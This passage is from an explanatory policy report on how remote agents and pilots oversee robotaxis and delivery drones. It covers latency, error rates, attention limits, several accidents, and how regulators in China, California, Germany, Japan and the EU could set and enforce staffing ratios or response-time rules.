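Even a low error rate could produce many wrong answers. In February 2026 Waymo's cars drove about 4 million miles a week. If remote agents answered one question for every 100 miles, or 40,000 a week, and got 99.9% right, they would still give 40 wrong answers a week. Most would probably cause nothing worse than an unnecessary detour, but a few might concern a school bus or a closed road.

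A company could reduce the risk by requiring two agents to agree before a car leaves a stop for a possible school bus. Two agents looking at the same poor image would often make the same mistake, so the second check would help less than if their errors were independent. With independent errors, two agents who were each wrong once in 1,000 answers would both be wrong once in a million. The second check would also take staff time, so the company would need more agents to keep waits the same.

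### Does signal delay matter?

Markey's office also asked whether the agent in Austin had received outdated information over a slow connection. Latency here means the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the operator, excluding the operator's thinking time. The figures come from the companies' letters and later correspondence with Markey's staff.

| Company | Typical one-way latency (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
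|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US centres | 150 | Not given |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 | Not given |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 | 500 |
| Nuro | 200 | Not given |
| Motional | 300 from vehicle to agent; 80 in return | Not given |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not given | Not given |

Markey's office argues that dangerous situations can arise in tenths of a second, so an operator seeing outdated images could give harmful advice. It cites a 2019 paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues to show that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It acknowledges that no comparable limit for remote assistance exists in research or federal standards. Each company has therefore set its own limit. Waymo's delay is two-thirds longer from abroad than from within the United States.

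The companies reply that an adviser doesn't need an instant connection, because the vehicle keeps steering and braking while it waits. Zoox says its cars would not act on outdated advice that conflicts with what they detect. Waymo adds that latency depends more on the route through the network than on physical distance. Its American centres are over 1,000 miles apart but have the same latency.

For most requests, the companies have the better argument. At Waymo's median latency, a signal takes about half a second to reach an overseas agent and return, 0.2 seconds longer than with an American agent. A car moving at 25 mph travels about 7 feet in that extra time, compared with over 180 feet in the five seconds an agent might spend studying the scene. Many cars are also stationary while they wait.

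Latency is also a poor explanation for the mistake in Austin. The agent was in Michigan, where Waymo's median delay is 150 milliseconds, and the bus was standing still with its stop arms out. An image several seconds old should have shown much the same scene.

Half of all signals take longer than the median, though, and some could be seriously delayed. Waymo gave Markey no worst-case figure. If the connection becomes too slow, Waymo tells agents to escalate the problem, and its cars are designed to find a safe place to pull over.

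The companies' argument doesn't cover Tesla's remote driving. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, a car travels more than 4 feet in 300 milliseconds, far enough to hit a person standing close to it. Tesla's software checks the connection first, but the company gave no latency figures.

### Understanding a scene in a few seconds

An operator who answers a call starts with almost no knowledge of the street. Experiments on drivers returning to the controls of automated cars give some idea of how long catching up takes. Lu, Coster and de Winter, in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (2017), showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road lasting between 1 and 20 seconds. They then asked the participants to place the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and estimate the cars' relative speeds. Participants placed the cars more accurately as the clips got longer, up to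 about 7 to 12 seconds, while their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds.

Remote agents have some advantages over those participants. They are trained, see the scene through several cameras and usually answer a narrow question. But a city junction is more complicated than a three-lane road, and the agent may never have seen it before. An agent could plausibly answer "may I pass this parked lorry?" correctly within two or three seconds, but a correct answer that fast is much less plausible for a crash scene where police are directing traffic.

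People also tend to miss things they rarely encounter. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools among other objects in simulated baggage. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but about 30% when only 1% did. An agent who has approved hundreds of ordinary requests may overlook the rare one that should be refused. Better software could make this worse if it removes the varied requests and leaves a long run of easy confirmations.

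People also miss more after watching for a long time. Norman Mackworth's *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948) describes volunteers who watched a pointer move round a blank clock face for two hours and reported when it made an unusually large jump. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half-hour. Drone pilots have to watch for trouble too, so long shifts with few events are a concern even when each pilot has few drones.

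May Mobility requires its agents to take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes they work. Waymo withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining before the agent can return. Like many call centres, Waymo judges agents on both correctness and handling time. Those two measures can conflict, since an agent who takes another five seconds to look for a school bus's stop arm will do worse on handling time.

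The operator ratio can affect the quality of agents' answers as well as how long cars wait for them. If ten cars are in the queue, an agent has a reason to hurry with the current one. But having fewer cars per agent won't help an agent who has a bad camera view, misunderstands the question or doesn't know the local rule.

### When the danger arrives before the call

Waymo told Markey that remote assistance isn't designed to help its cars avoid collisions in real time. In January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph in Santa Monica, California, braked but hit a pupil on foot, who reported minor injuries. No remote agent could have understood the scene in time to prevent the impact. According to the NTSB, an agent in Michigan called 911 after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb.

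The agent could still reduce the harm after the collision. The Waymo car stopped in its lane almost immediately and moved to the kerb later, on the agent's directions, whereas Cruise's car had pulled over by itself in October 2023 with a pedestrian underneath. But agents may not always be able to check before the car pulls over, since Waymo says it designs its cars to do so after a collision whether or not an agent has confirmed it.

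People had more time to act in two drone collisions in Tolleson, Arizona, on 1 October 2025. A mobile crane arrived at a building site at 5:30 am, and workers had raised it by 8:00, according to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*. NTSB (2025) puts the first impact, by an Amazon MK30 delivery drone, at about 9:49. The crane operator felt it, stopped work and was investigating when another MK30 hit the crane. NTSB's (2025) report on the second drone puts that impact at about 9:58.

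Nobody was hurt, but both drones were badly damaged and their batteries caught fire. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reported that the first drone's last broadcast altitude was about 200 feet. Amazon said its own review found no problem with the drones or the technology supporting them. It still added visual inspections to look for moving obstructions such as cranes, according to Fox Business' *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation*.

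The crane had been in place for nearly two hours before the first drone hit it. A drone that doesn't recognise a crane can't alert its pilot to it, and the pilot may see nothing wrong on the screen. Amazon has added inspections in which people look for hazards the drones might miss, but a drones-per-pilot ratio doesn't count this work.

People had another opportunity to intervene in the nine minutes between the impacts. Even with a large fleet, a pilot who learned immediately that a drone had been lost could have stopped other flights in the area if one command could hold or recall them all. But the pilot would have needed at least to suspect that the cause was still there. Automatically pausing flights near any lost drone would remove the need for that judgment, though it would also cancel some deliveries after ordinary faults.

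In November 2026 another Amazon drone hit power lines and a garage in suburban Detroit (Betz, 2026, *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable*). The FAA and the NTSB are investigating, according to *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* (Aviation Week, 2026). Cables, like crane booms, can be thin and hard to detect, but it is too early to treat the two accidents as the same kind of failure.

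A pilot who knows something is wrong may still not stop the flight. At a 2024 drone show in Orlando, Florida, the pilot lost control of 43 drones but continued the show, and one drone seriously injured a seven-year-old boy. The pilot told investigators that intervening could have created more hazards. The NTSB found that the flight area was 59 feet out of position and that the pilot had not updated the software boundary before take-off, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash that seriously* (2026).

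The company, Sky Elements, now requires two certified pilots at every show, which halves the number of drones per pilot. It also requires an independent check of the show's settings before take-off. That check deals more directly with the errors in Orlando, because the drone that hit the boy was in the air for less than a minute.

### What Waymo's crash record can show

Individual accidents can't show whether remote operators prevent more harm than they cause. Waymo's main evidence of safety is a comparison with human drivers in the same areas. The company told Markey in February 2026 that its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse over their first 127 million driverless miles. This figure is Waymo's own and is now old. At 4 million miles a week, its cars would have more than doubled that distance by December.

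The comparison covers the whole service, including the cars, their software, the remote staff and Waymo's decisions about where and when to operate, so it can't isolate the staff's contribution. For example, two hypothetical companies could each record ten serious crashes over the same distance. At company A, the software alone would cause ten, and remote agents neither prevent nor cause any. At company B, the software alone would cause 30, but agents prevent 22 and cause two through bad advice. Company A could double the number of cars per agent without affecting its record, while company B might have many more crashes if its agents couldn't keep up.

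Crash figures also omit harm and danger that don't involve a crash. They wouldn't include the Austin car, which hit nobody, or a robotaxi that delays an ambulance.

Markey sought more direct evidence by asking about every recorded crash, near miss or disengagement in which remote assistance had played a part. Motional said it had no such crashes or near misses. Waymo and May Mobility withheld the information as confidential, while Zoox referred him to its federal crash reports. Interiano, replying for Aurora, repeated that its specialists only give advice. Tesla did not answer the question. Waymo's reply did not mention the incident in Austin, which had happened five weeks earlier.

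Waymo pointed to an independent audit by TÜV SÜD, a safety certification organisation, in 2025. The auditors spent several days at a remote assistance centre, reviewed training and practices, and confirmed that the work met the industry's definition of assistance rather than driving. As Waymo describes it, the audit examined whether the company followed good procedures, not how many crashes its agents prevented.

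The companies already collect much of the data needed to answer that question. Waymo logs every interaction between an agent and a car, and May Mobility recreates some badly handled sessions in simulation to train its staff. They could use similar simulations to estimate what a car would have done with no answer, a correct answer or a late one. A company that published those results, along with its rate of wrong answers, would give outsiders a much better idea of what its remote staff contribute to safety. The simulations would still miss cases where the car should have asked for help but didn't, so investigators would have to look for those in crash reports and complaints.

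## What have regulators required, and could a required ratio be enforced?

In 2023 China's transport ministry published a limit of three driverless taxis per remote safety officer. California, Germany and Japan also regulate remote staff but do not set a ratio. A regulator could enforce a ratio if it defined which staff and vehicles to count and had minute-by-minute records. Even full compliance would not show that cars get help in time, but other requirements could test that more directly.

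### China's limit of three taxis per officer

The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles*, dated 21 November 2023, allow companies to use remote safety officers for "fully autonomous" taxis in designated areas if safety is assured and the city government approves. The ratio of officers to vehicles must be "no less than 1:3". Buses must have a driver or safety officer on board, and in principle lorries must too.

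IoT World Today's *China Reveals Self-Driving Vehicles Safety Guidelines* reported that each person could monitor up to three taxis. The ministry's looser wording sets a ratio of officers to vehicles, not a limit per person, so a company with 10 officers and 30 taxis would comply even if one officer watched 12 and the others watched two each.

The wording also leaves open whether the officers must be on duty. A company with 300 taxis needs 100 officers. If it could count off-duty officers, and staffing each position around the clock took four people, only 25 officers would be at work at once, with 12 taxis each.

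The clause may not cover today's robotaxis. The guidelines require a safety officer on board any "highly autonomous" taxi. Duan, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), of the law firm Han Kun, explain in a note on a separate pilot scheme that this term means Level 4 in China. Pony.ai, one of China's largest robotaxi companies, describes its cars as Level 4. Read literally, the guidelines would require a safety officer to ride in each of them and allow remote officers only for Level 5 cars, which could drive wherever a person can.

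This is probably because the guidelines apply only to vehicles that China's industry ministry has approved as products, while cities can license robotaxis under separate rules for tests and demonstrations. The pilot scheme that Duan and colleagues describe, which four ministries announced in the same month, was even stricter and required safety officers to sit in the driver's seat.

The guidelines also have limited legal force. The ministry issued them on a trial basis, and they contain no penalties of their own. Transport departments can order a company to correct serious hazards, but they do so under existing laws on production safety and road transport. Cities have more power, because a company covered by the guidelines can't use remote officers without a city's approval. The ministry lets local authorities set stricter requirements but does not mention looser ones.

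The ministry did not explain why it chose three. Its stated aims were to guide the technology's development and standardise its use in transport, and its 2022 consultation draft also mentioned safety. The newsletter Understanding AI, quoted by Human Progress, attributes the ratio to concerns about traffic safety and the jobs of millions of taxi drivers. The concern about jobs is plausible but does not appear in the guidelines.

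The officers' duties help explain such a low number. The China Academy of Transportation Sciences (2025), the transport ministry's research body, wrote in January that the industry had no agreed definition of a remote safety officer. It had studied practice at Baidu, Pony.ai and two other companies and was drafting a voluntary standard for the job. Under the draft, officers take an alcohol test before a shift, watch the vehicles and their surroundings throughout, and take control of a vehicle or pull it over when something goes wrong.

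China's limit of three vehicles per person applies to operators who monitor continuously and do some remote driving. Three live street scenes are already a lot for one person to watch. Waymo's agents have a different job, which is to wait for requests, so its 43 vehicles per agent can't be compared directly with China's limit.

### Has China loosened the limit?

Understanding AI reported the change, but it is hard to trace in official documents. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the guidelines, had found no final version by October 2025. The academy was still quoting the ratio that January. Regulators may have loosened it in practice by licensing more taxis under test rules to which the ratio does not apply. In June 2026 Shenzhen announced that companies could test and demonstrate fully driverless vehicles on public roads, according to Global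 Times' *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem* (2026).

Pony.ai's staffing figure is consistent with a limit looser than three taxis per officer but doesn't prove one. In the company's *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), its chief technology officer, Tiancheng Lou, said it needed only three people per 100 robotaxis for daily operations. A three-taxi limit would require 34 people per 100 taxis for remote supervision alone. But Lou had just described how the cars park and find chargers by themselves, so his three people may all be depot staff.

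An analyst also asked about remote assistance, and Lou said only that the number of vehicles per remote worker had "improved significantly". Baidu's current ratio is also unclear. Accounts of its mass stoppage in Wuhan in March 2026 don't show how many cars each remote operator was covering.

In August 2026, China's industry ministry announced a mandatory national safety standard for automated driving systems, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to People's Daily's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). Manufacturers will have to ensure that their systems are as safe as human drivers, The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported. Unlike the 2023 ratio, this requirement concerns results rather than staffing.

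### Rules without a ratio

California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted rules in April 2026 that require robotaxi companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds. The rules also set training and qualification requirements for remote drivers and assistants. Assembly Bill 1777, a state law whose main requirements took effect on 1 July 2026, requires a company to direct its cars to leave or avoid an emergency area within two minutes of an official's electronic notice.

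Waymo would have far exceeded the 30-second limit during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025. The city made 31 calls to Waymo's emergency hotline, which lasted five minutes on average, mostly on hold. The limit covers calls from the emergency services, but there is no equivalent limit for cars waiting for an agent's advice. A company could meet the limit by moving staff from helping cars to answering the phones.

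Germany's Road Traffic Act, amended in July 2021, requires a "technical supervisor" for driverless vehicles. This person can deactivate a vehicle and approve manoeuvres it proposes, but doesn't have to watch it continuously. The act sets no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor, but it requires the vehicle to reach a minimal risk condition by itself if the radio link breaks, and not to carry out a manoeuvre that would endanger people. A 2022 ordinance sets the supervisor's qualifications, which originally included an engineering degree or a technician's certificate.

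A 2019 guideline from Japan's transport ministry gave remote supervisors the legal obligations of a driver and required companies to provide the same safety as with a driver on board. Since April 2023, the Road Traffic Act has required a driverless service to have a permit and a designated supervisor, who may work remotely, but it does not set a number of vehicles per supervisor. Another ministry guideline, revised in September 2025, covers what the vehicle must be able to do, such as recognising hazards.

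Making supervisors personally responsible for their vehicles may limit the ratio even if the law sets no number. A supervisor responsible for ten vehicles has a reason to refuse an eleventh, as a drone pilot does under Part 107. This works only if the employer can't easily replace a supervisor who refuses.

The European Union's AI Act sets a minimum number of human reviewers for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a list, but not for vehicles. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. The requirement will apply from 2 December 2027, after a July 2026 amendment postponed the act's rules for such high-risk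 uses, The National Law Review reported that month.

Article 14(5) ties staffing to each decision, so an auditor can check whether each match has two recorded confirmations, regardless of how many people were on shift. An auditor could check a two-agent rule for school buses in the same way. Such a rule still would not ensure that the second person looked carefully, particularly if the first person's answer was already on the screen. Article 14(5)'s requirement to verify separately is meant to prevent that.

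| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Maximum vehicles per person |
|---|---|---|
| China, transport ministry guidelines | Trial version, issued November 2023 | 3, for "fully autonomous" taxis |
| California, motor vehicle rules | Adopted April 2026 | None |
| Germany, Road Traffic Act | Amended July 2021 | None |
| Japan, Road Traffic Act | Permit system since April 2023 | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Applies from 2 December 2027 | Not applicable; two people per identification |

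### Why a regulator might want a ratio

Passengers and city officials can understand a ratio such as "three taxis per officer", and an inspector can check it without judging the company's software. The ratio is this simple only if its terms are defined, since the invented company with 600 robotaxis could otherwise report anything from 0.7 to 60 vehicles per person. But the regulator has to define them only once, and every company's figures would then be comparable.

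A ratio can also apply from a service's first day, whereas a rule based on crash rates needs a long driving record. Lou told investors that proving safety "takes time and mileage", and that a company can't speed this up by putting thousands of cars on the road at once. Frank Mütze of the European Transport Safety Council, quoted in the council's *China mandates human supervisors in automated vehicles*, argued that driverless cars should have a professional backup driver until companies prove them safer than human drivers. One officer for three taxis is much less supervision than he asked for, but the reasoning is similar.

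Regulators who set a temporary ratio need to state how it will end. Otherwise companies won't know what evidence would change it, and officials may simply stop applying it. China's limit, whose status is uncertain, is an example.

The best argument for a low ratio is that it forces companies to hire as they grow, which leaves staff available for a surge in calls. At three cars per officer, a company that added 300 cars would need 100 more officers on duty. If every car called at once and each session took 30 seconds, the last car would wait 90 seconds. At Waymo's ratio of 43, it would wait 21.5 minutes.

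Those extra people help only if they can act, and in the Wuhan stoppage they could probably have done little beyond answering passengers' calls.

### Why a regulator might not

The extra staff would be expensive, and most would have little to do. In February 2026, Waymo had 3,000 vehicles and about 70 agents on duty. China's limit would have required 1,000. The 70 agents could handle at most 70 sessions at a time, so 1,000 agents doing the same work would have been busy no more than 7% of the time. Boredom would also make some of the extra agents less effective. Officers who watch three cars continuously would be busier, but the company would be paying for monitoring that its cars may not need.

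A uniform ratio also requires the same staffing for good and bad software. Suppose two companies each run 400 cars under a limit of 20 cars per agent. The first company's cars need help 3% of the time and keep an average of 12 agents busy, while the second company's cars need help 0.3% of the time and keep one or two busy. Both companies must have 20 agents on duty, so the second company's better software doesn't reduce its staffing costs.

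A regulator could let a company assign more cars to each remote agent as its cars request help less often. This would reward better software, but also software that fails to request help when it should. A fixed ratio avoids this problem because the company needs the same staff however rarely its cars request help. A regulator that relaxes a ratio because requests have fallen should therefore also look for cases where cars should have requested help but didn't.

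Companies could fill the required positions with idle or unqualified people. China's guidelines partly address this by requiring safety officers to know traffic law, the routes and the automated systems, and to be able to take control in an emergency. In September 2025 the China Road Traffic Safety Association published a separate standard for training and assessing them. An inspector could count only certified people who are logged in and available, though a certificate can't show whether someone is paying attention.

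The most fundamental objection to a required ratio is that it regulates staffing, when the public cares about injuries, blocked ambulances and illegal manoeuvres. A company could always comply and its remote operators could still give a wrong answer about a school bus. A staffing minimum could still be useful, as driving licences are without guaranteeing good driving, because it could reduce one known risk, long waits, while other rules deal with the rest. But companies have not published harm rates at different ratios, so a regulator has no accident data to help it choose between three, 20 and 40 vehicles per operator.

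### What an inspector would need

An enforceable ratio needs a time period and definitions of a vehicle in service and an operator on duty. Suppose a company keeps 20 agents on duty all day, with 200 cars in service for twelve hours and 600 for the other twelve. It averages 20 cars per agent over the day but has 30 per agent during the busy half. In the earlier example, more than half of requests had to wait at that ratio. A limit on the daily average would not prevent this, so the ratio has to apply minute by minute.

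Pooling agents across cities creates another loophole. If two cities each have 400 cars and share the same 20 agents, the company could report 20 cars per agent to both cities, when the true figure is 40. A city can't detect the double counting from its own records. The company would have to report all the pooled agents and the cars they cover, or divide each agent's time among the cities.

Shift records would show when agents logged in, took breaks and changed tasks, and which certificates they held. Payroll data could confirm that the agents were real people working those hours. Inspectors can visit a control room, but a Californian inspector can't easily visit an agent in the Philippines, so the electronic records would matter more than a headcount. The Chinese academy's draft would produce some of these records, because it requires officers to recheck each vehicle's condition at a handover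 and to stay until the operations platform confirms their departure.

Request logs would also show when each car asked for help, when an agent connected, what the agent answered and what the car then did. They should include requests that expired and how long the car had waited. Otherwise a company could improve its figures by letting difficult requests expire.

China requires robotaxi companies to send authorities important vehicle data in real time. Cars must also save data from at least the 90 seconds before an accident or system failure. The data covers ten items, including speed, camera footage and any remote commands the car received, but not who sent a command or how many other cars that person was responsible for. An investigator could therefore see what a remote officer told a car but would need the company's records to determine whether the officer was overloaded.

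Daily figures can also hide the worst hour. Suppose a company receives 10,000 requests in a day, including 200 during a one-hour power cut. If it leaves those 200 cars waiting for 20 minutes but answers every other request within three seconds, it can truthfully report that it answered 98% of the day's requests within three seconds. Inspectors would need response times for each city's worst hour, including the longest waits.

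A regulator also needs a practical penalty. After the Wuhan stoppage, China stopped issuing new robotaxi licences in April 2026, reviewed the whole industry and resumed issuing them after the review ended in late June. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) attributes this account to people familiar with the matter, and adds that hundreds of robotaxis came off Wuhan's streets. The freeze shows that a regulator can limit fleets without a ratio, but it also held back companies whose cars had not stopped. Capping one company's fleet in one city until its waiting times improved would be more proportionate.

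### What the audit of Waymo covered

An outside audit by TÜV SÜD in 2025 confirmed that Waymo's agents assist the cars and do not drive them. That distinction largely determines how many cars one person can cover, and an inspector could not establish it just by counting agents and cars.

Waymo's account of the audit doesn't give the ratio for cars in service, the longest waits, the share of wrong answers or the number of requests that lapsed. These figures aren't public, though the auditors may have seen them. A visit of a few days would also be unlikely to coincide with an emergency like the December power cut, when procedures that normally work may fail.

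A regulator could require such audits every year and set their scope. Inspectors could see the detailed logs in confidence, while the company published a few standard results. One could be the share of requests that waited more than a minute in each city's worst hour. This would reveal much less about Waymo's engineering than its request rates, which it treats as a trade secret, and would be more useful to people delayed by its cars.

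### Requirements that test the response

A limit on waiting times would directly regulate how quickly cars get help. A cap of 20 cars per agent would allow both the lone agent and the pool of 20 agents in the earlier example, but a rule requiring answers to 95% of requests within three seconds would allow only the pool. A waiting-time limit would also let a company with better software employ fewer people.

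Regulators must choose carefully which event ends the time limit. If it ends when an agent connects, a company can comply even if its agents are slow to answer. Ending it at the agent's reply would prevent that, but would give the company a reason to rush agents through difficult scenes. A regulator could reduce this pressure by setting a strict limit for connecting, allowing more time for the answer and checking a sample of answers for mistakes.

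A regulator could require proof that cars stop safely when no remote operator responds. It could disconnect test cars without warning on a fast road, in a tunnel and at a junction with dark signals, then record where each one stops. A car that stops in a live lane should not pass merely because it meets the definition of a minimal risk condition. The test should include many cars at once, because 100 cars that all pull over need about 600 metres of free kerb.

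Companies already make claims that such tests could check. In Pony.ai's *First Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), Lou said its cars can drive normally without a network or satellite positioning signal, and can find a safe place to pull over if a component fails. He also said a remote assistant can't cause an accident through wrong input or network delay, because the car is responsible for avoiding collisions. Waymo's similar safeguard failed in Austin, so tests should include cases where the car receives false information as well as cases where it receives none.

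Surge tests would show whether a company can handle many requests at once. If a quarter of a 400-car fleet requested help at the same time, 20 free agents would have five cars each. They would finish in two and a half minutes if each session took 30 seconds, or ten minutes if each took two minutes. A test with real agents and simulated streets would show which session length is realistic. The test should run without notice, at a normal staffing level, and include calls to the emergency hotline. It should also have cars send another request at the next junction, since repeated requests probably added to the queue in San Francisco.

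No test will cover every emergency, so a regulator could also require automatic fleet limits. For example, if too many cars waited more than a minute, the company would have to stop accepting new trips in that area. Zoox already reduces the number of cars it offers when its remote staff are too busy, but it sets its own threshold. In San Francisco, a limit triggered after ten minutes of long waits would have stopped new trips about 45 minutes before Waymo suspended its service.

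The trigger would need to count stopped cars as well as waiting requests, because a car that has lost its connection can't request help. It would also need to allow cars already carrying passengers to finish their trips or reach a safe place to let people out. A badly chosen threshold could withdraw a useful service because of a brief delay, or during an evacuation, when people need transport most. The regulator could test different thresholds against logs of past surges before making one binding.
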